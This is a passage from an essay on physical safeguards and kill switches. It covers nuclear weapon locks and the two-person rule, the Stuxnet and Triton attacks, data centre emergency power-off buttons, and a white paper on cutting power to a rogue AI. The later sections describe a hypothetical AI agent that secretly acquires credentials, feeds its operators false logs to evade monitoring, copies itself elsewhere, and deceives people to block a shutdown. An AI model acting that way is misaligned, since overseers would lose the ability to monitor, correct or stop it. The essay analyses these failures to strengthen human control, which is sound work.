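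No accident record could confirm such figures. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion show with 95% confidence only that the chance per accident was below about 9%. Even that limit is too low, because some of the bombs did not have their nuclear capsules installed. Destructive testing can't confirm the figures either. Donnell writes that no number of tests could cover every possible accident, so designers must build the safety in and then prove it to independent reviewers.

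The proof is possible because the parts are simple. A laboratory can measure the temperature at which a material melts or how much voltage an open switch withstands, and engineers can combine a few such measurements into an argument about the whole weapon. They can analyse a circuit breaker in a data centre the same way, but not a program with millions of lines. The resulting number for the weapon still depends on the argument being complete. In a 2001 history published by National Security Archive (2022), William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for decades, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

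Stevens also records that the new designs were slow to reach the weapons. In 1974 Sandia vice-president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven air-delivered weapons needed to be retired or refitted. His colleagues showed officials a board of burnt components to make the point. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), witnesses remembered Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, replying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. The secretary of defense did not permanently ban peacetime loading of one suspect missile on alert bombers until 1990, after a senator and the *Washington Post* had taken up the issue.

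### Coded locks against unauthorised use

A strong link opens for anyone who can send the right pattern, so it offers little protection against a determined person with access to the weapon. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, visited an air base where West German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without authorisation. The sentry didn't know, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

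A Permissive Action Link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a secret code. The Kennedy administration began introducing PALs in 1962. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation connects Kennedy's order with the aftermath of the Goldsboro accident. Concern about American weapons in allied hands explains the order better, because a code stops unauthorised people from using a weapon, and Goldsboro was a mechanical failure. Stevens likewise writes that Sandia developed the locks for weapons deployed overseas.

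Someone who has a weapon fitted with a PAL also needs a code to use it. The president can withhold the code from a base thousands of miles away, and the weapon stays locked without any action by the soldiers there. But a genuine order can't be carried out if the code doesn't arrive. The navy had long met a similar need on its ships with a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. According to Stevens, such a procedure was "intolerable" for missiles on submarines because it made them slower to launch.

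A code also protects a weapon only if the people who manage the code want it to. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the land-based Minuteman missiles, claimed that SAC had set the missiles' launch codes to zeros, which would have left the locks in place but useless against the crews. The Air Force denied it. In a 2014 email to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote of a "lack of locking codes on Minuteman missiles until 1977", which could mean either that the missiles had no working locks or that everyone knew the combination.

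The dispute is between Blair, a former insider who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and an institution with a reputation to protect. The motive he gave for the zeros is at least plausible. He thought that command of the most destructive forces in that period leaned much more towards "always" than "never". If he was right about the zeros, an inspector who checked only that the locks were installed and working would have found nothing wrong.

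### Dividing authority between two people

The people most able to misuse a nuclear weapon are those whose job is to handle it. In a 1959 study, Carlson listed an "overzealous" officer among the hazards, along with sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions". SAC had a "Two-Man Policy" by then. In October 1961, another Sandia report recommended coded controls and a rule that no one should have access to a weapon alone. Stevens, who helped write it, worried that the thorough training manuals could teach a malicious insider how the weapons worked, and proposed restricting them.

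Engineers built the two-person rule into bomber cockpits. Safety experts thought the existing arming control made it "too easy to arm a bomb", so they added a separate readiness switch, which a second crew member had to operate to confirm the intent to release the weapon. The B-52 that crashed at Goldsboro had both controls, and its crew flew with them sealed on "safe". The wreckage was too badly burnt to show the controls' final positions, but the state of the bombs suggests neither had moved.

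Like any two switches that must both act, a two-person rule makes a valid order more likely to fail, and it protects only the route it covers. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that one knowledgeable crew member with physical access could have bypassed the launch controls and caused an unauthorised flight, though nobody is known to have done so. Civilian officials judged the navy's proposed changes inadequate, and the navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on new hardware and procedures across the fleet.

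Blair said that two Minuteman crew members acting together could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. Dividing authority gives little protection when the two people collude, and even less if one pair can command far more than its own missiles. Stevens refused to approve a deployment plan for the Pershing II, an army missile of the 1980s, because exercises ran the launch countdown to one second before take-off. An army captain came up with the solution, a device in the missile's first stage that needed its own coded signal.

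Procedures can also lapse without malice. In 2007 the air force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, where they sat unguarded for hours. The incident led to a major shake-up of the service's leadership. A two-person rule would have been of little use, because the people handling the missiles did not realise they were nuclear-armed.

For companies that run powerful AI systems, the nuclear experience supports requiring two people for the most dangerous actions, such as copying a model's weights or removing its network restrictions. An administrator who could do either alone would be in much the same position as the Polaris crew member. The second person would need a separate credential and enough knowledge to object, since someone who approves every request adds little protection.

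### Idle weapons and running services

Nearly all these safeguards take advantage of nuclear weapons' long idle periods, which Sandia National Laboratories notes may last decades. A melted capacitor or a missing code leaves an idle weapon in its ordinary, safe state without interrupting any work. An AI service runs all day, so a safeguard designed to shut it down on failure interrupts work as soon as the safeguard breaks. General Power's complaint about readiness concerned a war that might never come, but the manager of an AI service could make the same complaint every time a safeguard tripped by mistake.

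The difference also affects which actions should need a second signature. One officer's refusal leaves a missile in its silo, but if shutting down an AI system took two approvals, one employee's refusal would leave it running. Letting one person stop the system and requiring two to restart it would be closer to the nuclear practice.

The published odds for strong links don't apply to a hostile AI system either. They describe how rarely a fire or a stray current would produce the right pattern by chance. An AI system that could read the pattern in a technical file, or persuade an employee to send it, would not be relying on chance. A coded stop for such a system needs a secret code, like a PAL's, stored where the system can't reach it.

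## The Natanz air gap and the Triton key switch

Fires and short circuits strike a safeguard at random, but an attacker can look for a way around it. Attackers did this at two industrial plants without breaking the physical safeguards. At Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, an air gap separated the control system from the internet, but people carried the malicious program Stuxnet across it on their equipment. Security firms exposed Stuxnet in 2010. At a refinery in Saudi Arabia, the safety controllers had a key switch that blocks reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allows reprogramming, and in 2017 intruders installed a program now called Triton.

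### How Stuxnet crossed the gap

Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast and break easily. Industrial controllers, small computers with no screen or keyboard, ran their motors and valves. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010) reason that Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, because these controls had no internet connection. Staff could have carried the drive in without knowing what was on it. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, so some equipment had to cross the air gap whenever a program changed.

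Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers went through the plant's contractors, who had legitimate access and weaker security than the plant. Sooner or later, the contractors would connect their laptops and USB sticks to the plant's most critical systems, "unchallenged by any guards". He writes that security specialists had worried for years about malicious insiders but had overlooked insiders who help an attacker unwittingly.

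Stuxnet kept a record of every computer it infected. Using these records, Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traces about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one organisation, someone had plugged the same USB stick into three computers. Symantec says a contractor may have carried the worm into the target facility, but also allows for a willing insider.

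The program also spread beyond Natanz. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner attributes this to contractors who took their infected laptops to other clients, some of which may also have had air gaps.

The attackers could not have called the campaign off. Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that could disable the malicious code on an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers the attackers used to reach infected computers. Anyone who keeps a machine behind an air gap has a similar problem, since a stop order sent over a network won't reach it and somebody has to be on site to switch it off.

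### Valid signatures and normal readings

Some versions of Stuxnet included drivers, low-level programs that newer versions of Windows may reject if they lack a valid signature. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed one with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a chip company with offices in Taiwan. Verisign, which managed such certificates, revoked it on 16 July, nearly six months later. The next day researchers found another driver, signed with a certificate from a second company, JMicron, and Verisign revoked that certificate within a week. Symantec wrote at the time that the attackers had either stolen the private keys or found a way to get their files signed. The two companies had offices close together, so a thief may have visited both. Leaked signing keys have since weakened the start-up checks on ordinary PCs too. An air gap makes a stolen signature harder to deal with, because somebody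 has to carry the revocation in by the same route as the malware.

Only the 2010 versions of Stuxnet beat both the air gap and the signature checks, though Stuxnet as a whole is often described as having done so. The earliest sample that Symantec lists, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. Most of the damage that analysts attribute to Stuxnet had happened by the end of January 2010, less than a week after the first known signature. The attackers therefore probably did that damage without the stolen certificates.

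The plant's displays did not reveal the attack. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) reports that an early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. It took over the protection system, which was supposed to isolate broken centrifuges and release excess pressure. Langner found that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the pressure rose. The later version changed the centrifuges' speed and stopped the controller from updating its figures, so any screen that showed the speed would have kept the last normal value.

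Langner thinks that staff could eventually have heard the motors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound reached them directly, while every reading on their screens depended on the infected controller. The Therac-25 had the same weakness before its repairs.

### About a thousand centrifuges

Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They worked from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the plant's cascades, groups of 164 linked centrifuges. The problems were mostly in one module of 18 cascades.

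| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Iran's centrifuges broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. At that rate, about 220 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak would fail in three months, so losing 1,000 in the same time would be more than four times the normal rate. Stuxnet's code also listed a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, within one hertz of the figure officials gave for the Iranian machine.

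The case that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz has gaps. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor power supply that Stuxnet was designed to target, and the centrifuges could instead have failed because a batch was badly made. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same three months. President Ahmadinejad and the head of Iran's atomic agency both had reasons to play down the damage. Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the agency head said that Iran had stopped the virus before it did harm.

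Two months after their first assessment, Albright and colleagues called the attack's effect significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) finds the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. Langner points out that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. It probably broke centrifuges at Natanz, but the figure of 1,000 is the number of machines Iran replaced, some of which may have failed for other reasons.

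### The wider record of air gaps

Natanz was one of many isolated networks that attackers have entered. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malicious toolsets then known to target air-gapped networks, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap and were designed for some form of spying. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later case in which a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from European governments' isolated systems at least three times.

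We can't calculate a failure rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many air gaps have held or how many breaches went undetected. But seventeen toolsets over 15 years is a small number compared with ordinary malware, and ESET associates such tools mainly with governments, so an air gap seems to keep out most attackers. Since the toolsets commonly rely on USB drives, ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever an organisation can manage without them, and cleaning every drive before it is plugged in.

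### A safety controller with a lock on it

Refineries keep the computers that prevent disasters separate from those that run the plant day to day. A safety controller monitors sensors for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. If it detects one, it shuts the process down without waiting for a person. E&E News, whose reporters reconstructed the Saudi case from interviews and unpublished documents, compares the controller to a household circuit breaker. Unlike a breaker, a safety controller runs a program to determine when to act, so anyone who can change the program can change what triggers a shutdown.

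The Triconex controllers at the refinery, made by the French company Schneider Electric, had a physical lock against this. Engineers turn a key on the controller to "program" to load new instructions and back to "run" afterward. An intruder in another country can't turn the key, even with a stolen password. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, Triton could install itself only if the key was in the "program" position and it had access to the safety network, remotely or on site.

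The intruders had gained remote access to the Petro Rabigh complex, on the Red Sea coast, by May 2017. They entered its office network through a badly configured firewall and moved from there to the network that held the safety controllers. An air gap would have blocked that route. The intruders infected at least six controllers, and E&E News reports that they could overwrite only those whose key switch had been left in "program".

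### Two shutdowns

In early June 2017 one of the controllers tripped and took part of the complex offline. Everything else seemed to be working normally. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) records that they attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and that the plant restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

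At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The controllers contain redundant processors that check one another's code, and investigators found that this check had failed. The controllers were fail-closed, so when they could not verify their own program, they put the plant in a safe state. The shutdown led investigators to the malware.

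The plant stayed shut for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems too low for the complete shutdown it describes. E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. Either most of the complex kept running or the estimate leaves out most of the cost.

Nobody was hurt. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to E&E News's sources, said the worst case would have been a release of toxic gas or an explosion. The security firm FireEye, in an analysis quoted by Security Affairs, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers shut the plant down in August by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. The self-check therefore caught a mistake by the attackers and might not have caught a version of Triton without that mistake. Langner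 had warned four years earlier that designers had never intended the redundancy in safety systems to withstand a cyber attack.

The June shutdown was a missed opportunity to find the intruders. Schneider's engineers treated it as an equipment fault, much as the Therac-25's operators had treated their malfunction messages. The engineers had better grounds, since they had taken the device apart and no one had ever publicly reported an attack on a safety controller. But a safety device that stops a healthy plant for no visible reason may have been tampered with, and the plant restarted before anyone had ruled out tampering.

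### Sanctions and an indictment

In 2018 FireEye linked the attack to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020).

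A US grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2022. They allege that he and others installed Triton to stop the safety systems from working, and that it instead caused two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. They also allege that the group tried and failed in 2018 to break into a US company that ran similar refineries. The charges remain allegations. The indictment did not name the refinery, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh. Within days of the unsealing, the Treasury added Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director to its sanctions list, CyberScoop reported.

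### Why keys stay turned and gaps get bridged

An engineer can have ordinary reasons to leave a key in "program". Another change may be due tomorrow, and on a 3,000-acre site the cabinet may be far away. The plant runs just as well with the key in either position, so leaving it turned causes no problem that anyone will notice that day. A microwave oven won't heat anything until the cook closes the door, but nothing comparable forces an engineer to turn the key back.

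An intruder can overwrite a controller at any time if engineers leave its key in "program", but only during about 0.3% of the month (2 ÷ 730 hours) if they reprogram it for two hours a month and turn the key back each time. Turning the key back doesn't fully protect the controller, because an intruder who already controls the engineers' computer can wait for the next legitimate change, and the intruders at Petro Rabigh had months to do so.

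The same kind of work can also weaken air gaps, but the staff have less choice about it. Langner notes that engineers could configure many controllers only by plugging in a laptop. A plant also depends on outside contractors for specialised jobs, who bring their own tools and serve other clients. Remote access saves a contractor the journey but leaves the plant with a permanent outside connection. An AI company that trains models offline would also have to bring in data, software updates and spare parts.

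### The advice after Triton

The wording of the ICS-CERT notice shows that most of Schneider's advice to customers after the attack was already in its standard manuals. The company asked them to keep safety controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave them in "program" mode, and to set operators' screens to display an alarm whenever the key was in that position. It also told them to put safety systems on an isolated network, never to connect the engineering computers to any other network, and to scan every USB drive and disc before use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised removing the key and storing it securely.

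The US authorities also recommended that operators keep safety systems off the internet and behind firewalls, and use secure connections for any remote access, while remembering that such connections can have flaws too. Schneider and US government analysts had found two software flaws in the controller while studying Triton. Schneider urged customers to upgrade to a newer model and offered to check existing controllers for the malware.

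The alarm draws attention to a forgotten key, which otherwise has no visible effect, but it appears on a screen, and Natanz showed that attackers can make a control system display normal conditions. A key in a supervisor's drawer is better evidence because the supervisor can check it by opening the drawer. In 2020 Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* and a matching notice from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module*, repeated the advice about the alarm and isolated networks for older products. The plant's staff have to follow this advice every day, though repeating it takes the maker little effort.

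### Bad habits or unused locks

These cases can be read as showing that physical controls fail because people have to work with them. If a safeguard gets in the way of routine work, people will gradually stop using it properly, and a designer who assumes they will always follow the rules makes the same kind of mistake as one who assumes software has no flaws. On this reading, the key switch and the air gap gave managers a false sense of security. Langner sees the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet as a sign that people had misunderstood the attack.

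The other reading is that physical controls work when people use them. The best evidence is E&E News's report that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in "program", which suggests that the key could stop a skilled group that had already got past a firewall and taken over much of the network. When the refinery's security team later changed passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the intruders intercepted the codes, but they had no comparable way to turn a key.

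The second reading fits the key switch better, although the key blocks only one route into the controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports flaws in the module that connects Triconex controllers to a network. Even with the key in "run", an attacker could exploit these flaws to disable the safety system or prepare a later attack on its program. A plant that relies on the key still has to protect the other routes.

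The first reading fits the air gap better. A refinery can run for years with its keys in "run" except during maintenance, so leaving them in another position is a lapse that managers can correct. Natanz could not have run for long without letting in people, laptops and files. Stricter checks would have made the air gap harder to cross, but each check would have had to recognise a program that no antivirus company understood at the time and whose 2007 version looked much like an ordinary project file for the controllers.

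## Cutting the power to a data centre

A computer stops when its power is cut, no matter who controls its software, so cutting the power is one of the first ideas people suggest for stopping a runaway AI system. This is harder than it sounds, even when the system runs in a single building, because the engineers who design data centres work hard to keep the power on.

### From the grid to the rack

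Electricity usually reaches a large data centre over high-voltage lines from the grid. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a row of steel cabinets full of heavy circuit breakers, divides the supply among the parts of the building. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries, and on to distribution panels that feed the racks holding the servers. If the grid fails, the batteries immediately take over and power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators outside start. An automatic switch then connects the building to the generators.

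A person can break this path at any point, but a break on the grid's side of the batteries stops very little.

| Where the break is | Who can make it | What happens to the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Grid line or substation | Utility or grid operator | Batteries, then generators, keep them running |
| Main switchgear | Data centre staff | The same, unless staff also shut down the generators and batteries |
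| Between the batteries and the racks | Data centre staff | Every server on that circuit loses its supply at once |
| Rack or single server | Anyone who can reach it | Only those servers stop |

Many servers have two power cords on separate circuits, so they keep running if one cord fails. To stop such a server by cutting its power, staff have to cut both. They can also turn servers off remotely through a small management chip in each one, but this method depends on software an attacker may control.

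### Why computer rooms have an off button

An emergency power-off (EPO) button cuts power between the backup batteries and the servers, so backup power can't keep the servers running. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* explains Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, which covers these buttons. Article 645 requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in a computer room, or in a marked zone of it. A similar control must shut off the room's own cooling and close the dampers that keep fire and smoke from spreading.

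The rule goes back to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, according to library research by Richard Schlosser, a data centre designer, reported in TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code*. The fire started in an Air Force computer room with no sprinklers and burned for more than five hours, fed by magnetic tape. Congress then asked the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code, to write rules for computer rooms, and these included a kill switch.

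*History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)* (Donelan, 2007) attributes the idea of an emergency power-off button to IBM, whose mainframe computers had burned in a fire, and says its purpose was to protect property rather than lives. Firefighters later saw the button as a life-saving measure, because they may have to enter the room with axes and hoses.

The button is also a condition for using looser wiring rules. Electricians must normally follow strict rules for cables in spaces that carry a building's air, such as the gap under a computer room's raised floor. Article 645 relaxes those rules for computer rooms, and EC&M explains that the owner accepts the off button in return, to offset the extra fire risk. According to *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, only computer rooms that use the looser rules need a button,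 but most people, including licensed electricians, think every computer room must have one.

The fire safety standard NFPA 75 requires the release of fire-suppressing gas to cut power to the electronic equipment automatically, unless a risk assessment shows that the equipment needs continuous power. A hospital's data centre might qualify for this exception, since losing its computers could endanger more people than the fire.

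### Folsom, April 2007

The button's simplicity also makes it useful to a saboteur. At 11:23 p.m. on Sunday 15 April 2007, Lonnie Denison, a computer specialist employed by a contractor, pressed the button at the Folsom site of the California Independent System Operator, the non-profit company that manages the state's wholesale power grid. SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI Arrests One in Power-Grid Sabotage*, citing the FBI's affidavit, reports that he broke the glass plate over the button with a hammer and cut power to most of the data centre.

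Denison's employer had warned several days earlier that he should be denied access, as Miller (2007) recounts in *Guilty Plea in EPO Incident at Power Facility*. He had already lost his computer privileges, and an attempt to log in that evening failed. But according to Control Global's *More about the Incident at Folsom* (2007), the card readers and a handprint scanner still let him into the high-security rooms a few hours later, so he could reach the switch.

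*Unix admin tried to axe power grid* (McMillan, 2007) reports that the data centre was down for about two hours and that 20 technicians needed about seven hours to restore it fully. In a press release that week, California ISO (2007) said that its markets were working by 3 a.m. and all its computers by 6 a.m. The reported cost of $14,000 works out at $100 per technician-hour (20 × 7 = 140 hours), so it probably covers little beyond the repair work.

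Accounts differ on how much danger the power cut caused. A police officer assigned to the case wrote in an affidavit that it left the grid vulnerable to shortages, and that the effects would have been far worse in the morning, when demand is higher. California ISO said that grid operations and customers were unaffected, because the computers that help run the grid stayed on. The computers that failed handled the electricity market, where the company buys and sells power to match supply with demand. Losing them late on a Sunday did little harm, but it's unclear from the company's statement what would have happened on a hot afternoon.

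The next day Denison emailed a bomb threat, and the company evacuated about 500 people and moved control of the grid to a second centre within minutes. The FBI arrested him on 18 April, after surveillance footage and his own security code identified him. UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) records that he pleaded guilty in December to attempted damage of an energy facility, a felony. He faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and the court set his sentencing for 29 February 2008. California ISO began reviewing its security procedures.

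A two-person rule like the one for nuclear weapons would have stopped Denison, who acted alone. It would also have delayed a firefighter, who can't wait for a second person's approval during a fire. The button's designers chose speed, so one person with a hammer could shut down the data centre in seconds and create a night's work for 20 people.

The second control centre kept California's grid under control when staff had to abandon the first. A company that runs an AI service from two sites has the same protection against fires and saboteurs, but this also means that deliberately cutting the power to only one site will not stop the service.

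### Accidental presses and the 2011 code

Some outages were accidents rather than sabotage like Denison's. The code used to require a button at every main exit, and people leaving the room mistook it for the door release. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* says accidental presses were once a major cause of data centre outages. Donelan had no firm data, but in his experience they had caused more outages than sprinklers going off by accident.

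Trinity Information Services, a healthcare computing company in Michigan, had two unwanted shutdowns. The first came on Easter Sunday 2003, when its new data centre was starting to run clinical software. Tom Roberts, who managed the building, then persuaded the local fire marshal to let him bypass the buttons so that they would do nothing unless staff re-enabled them. But an error in the building's plans had hidden a loop in the circuit, so the bypass didn't work, and the system cut the power again in 2008.

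Roberts had believed for years that a live safeguard was switched off. The same kind of mistake in a drawing could leave a button dead without anyone noticing until an emergency. Only a test that cuts the power can rule this out, and the operators of a busy data centre have good reason to put one off.

A cover prevents an accidental press but does little against a determined insider, as Denison showed with his hammer. Designers can also add a short delay with an alarm, which gives staff time to cancel a mistaken press but very little time to reach a saboteur. The larger change was to the code itself. After data centre managers had complained for years without success, a group of them began working with fire officials in 2007 to find alternatives, and the 2011 edition adopted the result.

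Owners can now agree with the local inspector to put a single switch in a locked room that firefighters can enter. A data centre that must run continuously for public safety, national security or even business continuity needs no remote buttons if it meets certain conditions. These include smoke detection, a fire suppression system, an approved procedure for cutting the power, and qualified staff available at all times to guide the emergency services. Schlosser said that firefighters saw the change as "a big step backwards".

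The 2011 edition also made clear that Article 645 is optional. According to the trade magazine Mission Critical, a data centre that runs its cables overhead or has no raised floor probably doesn't need to comply with it. Some data centres may therefore have no emergency power-off button that a visitor could use to stop an AI system.

The conditions for doing without a button are still useful for stopping an AI system. A building that meets them has a written procedure for cutting the power and someone on site day and night who knows how to follow it, which is more than many kill paths have. But those staff have prepared for a fire, when nobody disputes that the power should go off. If someone phoned and told them to shut down a misbehaving AI system that was earning money for a customer, they would have to decide whether the caller had the authority to give that order.

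### Six rungs from monitoring to the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines that question of authority. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its operators' control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly enough. The paper covers American sites that serve models, meaning those that run them for users. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to find than training sites.

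Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least drastic at the bottom.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect trouble | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
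| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection defeats the effort, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
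| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The two lowest rungs already look weak. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may be able to evade monitoring during tests. Agents have also acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response.

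An off button inside the building (the fourth rung) is a better switch than the utility's (the sixth). The operator can cut the supply between the batteries and the servers, but a utility can cut it only before it reaches the building, so the batteries may keep the servers running. Officials who turn to the utility because the operator is reluctant are therefore relying on a switch that may not work.

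The ladder can fail for four reasons. The developer may be unwilling to act because it fears lawsuits or lost business. It may be unable to act because the system is running on its own. The system may have turned its credentials and monitoring against its operators. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control.

A capable AI system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. This would be a common cause failure, because the same adversary would be behind each one.

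### A rogue agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI system that runs on identifiable hardware but that its developer can't shut down. They chose this middle-range case over a threat to civilisation because officials facing such a threat might simply disregard the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space or computing capacity. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines that run it, so the third rung fails.

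Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and soon nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, which defeats the second rung. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also adapts faster than the defenders can respond, and gives the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong. Stuxnet similarly deceived the staff at Natanz by replaying normal sensor readings on their screens.

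An electrician could cut the agent's power in a few minutes, because it runs on known racks in a known building. The operator could shut off only those racks and leave its other customers running. But it would need to be confident that it had the right racks, and it would be switching off a paying customer whose own records showed nothing wrong. A careful lawyer might well advise the operator to wait for a court order.

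Colgan and colleagues expect the courts to be the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies won't act voluntarily. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

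### Backup power and the other ways an order can fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include the difficulty of finding the machines that run the agent, backup power on site, and several uncertainties about which laws and institutions would apply. Backup power is the best documented. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply.

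The US government has deliberately used data centres' ability to run on backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators, leaving more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, a federal emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials can evidently act fast when the grid is short of power. But these measures cause the public little disruption because the computers can keep working, so they offer no model for stopping an AI system.

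Some new sites won't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects meant to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity between them. A utility couldn't stop such a site by cutting its power. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators.

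Backup equipment also breaks. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid swings in AI computing's power draw are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems much sooner than expected. Some sites might therefore lose power if a utility cut them off, but officials can't know in advance which ones. They could also block diesel deliveries and wait for the tanks to empty, but the agent could act in the meantime.

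A sudden cut can also affect people outside the building. 404 Media describes lights flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from the regional grid. Sites with their own turbines are even more sensitive. In one design described in Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, the load on the generators could change by only about 1% per second. If it changed faster, their protection systems would wrongly register a fault and disconnect the load. At that rate, an orderly shutdown of the whole site would take well over a minute. An abrupt shutdown could black out everything else the turbines supply, possibly including the cooling and lights that staff still need.

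Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals don't address these problems, because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. For example, one of the shutdown laws proposed in 2026 would require a "kill switch", but DW explains that this means a company would disable or throttle its own technical processes instead of throwing a physical switch.

### Copies running elsewhere

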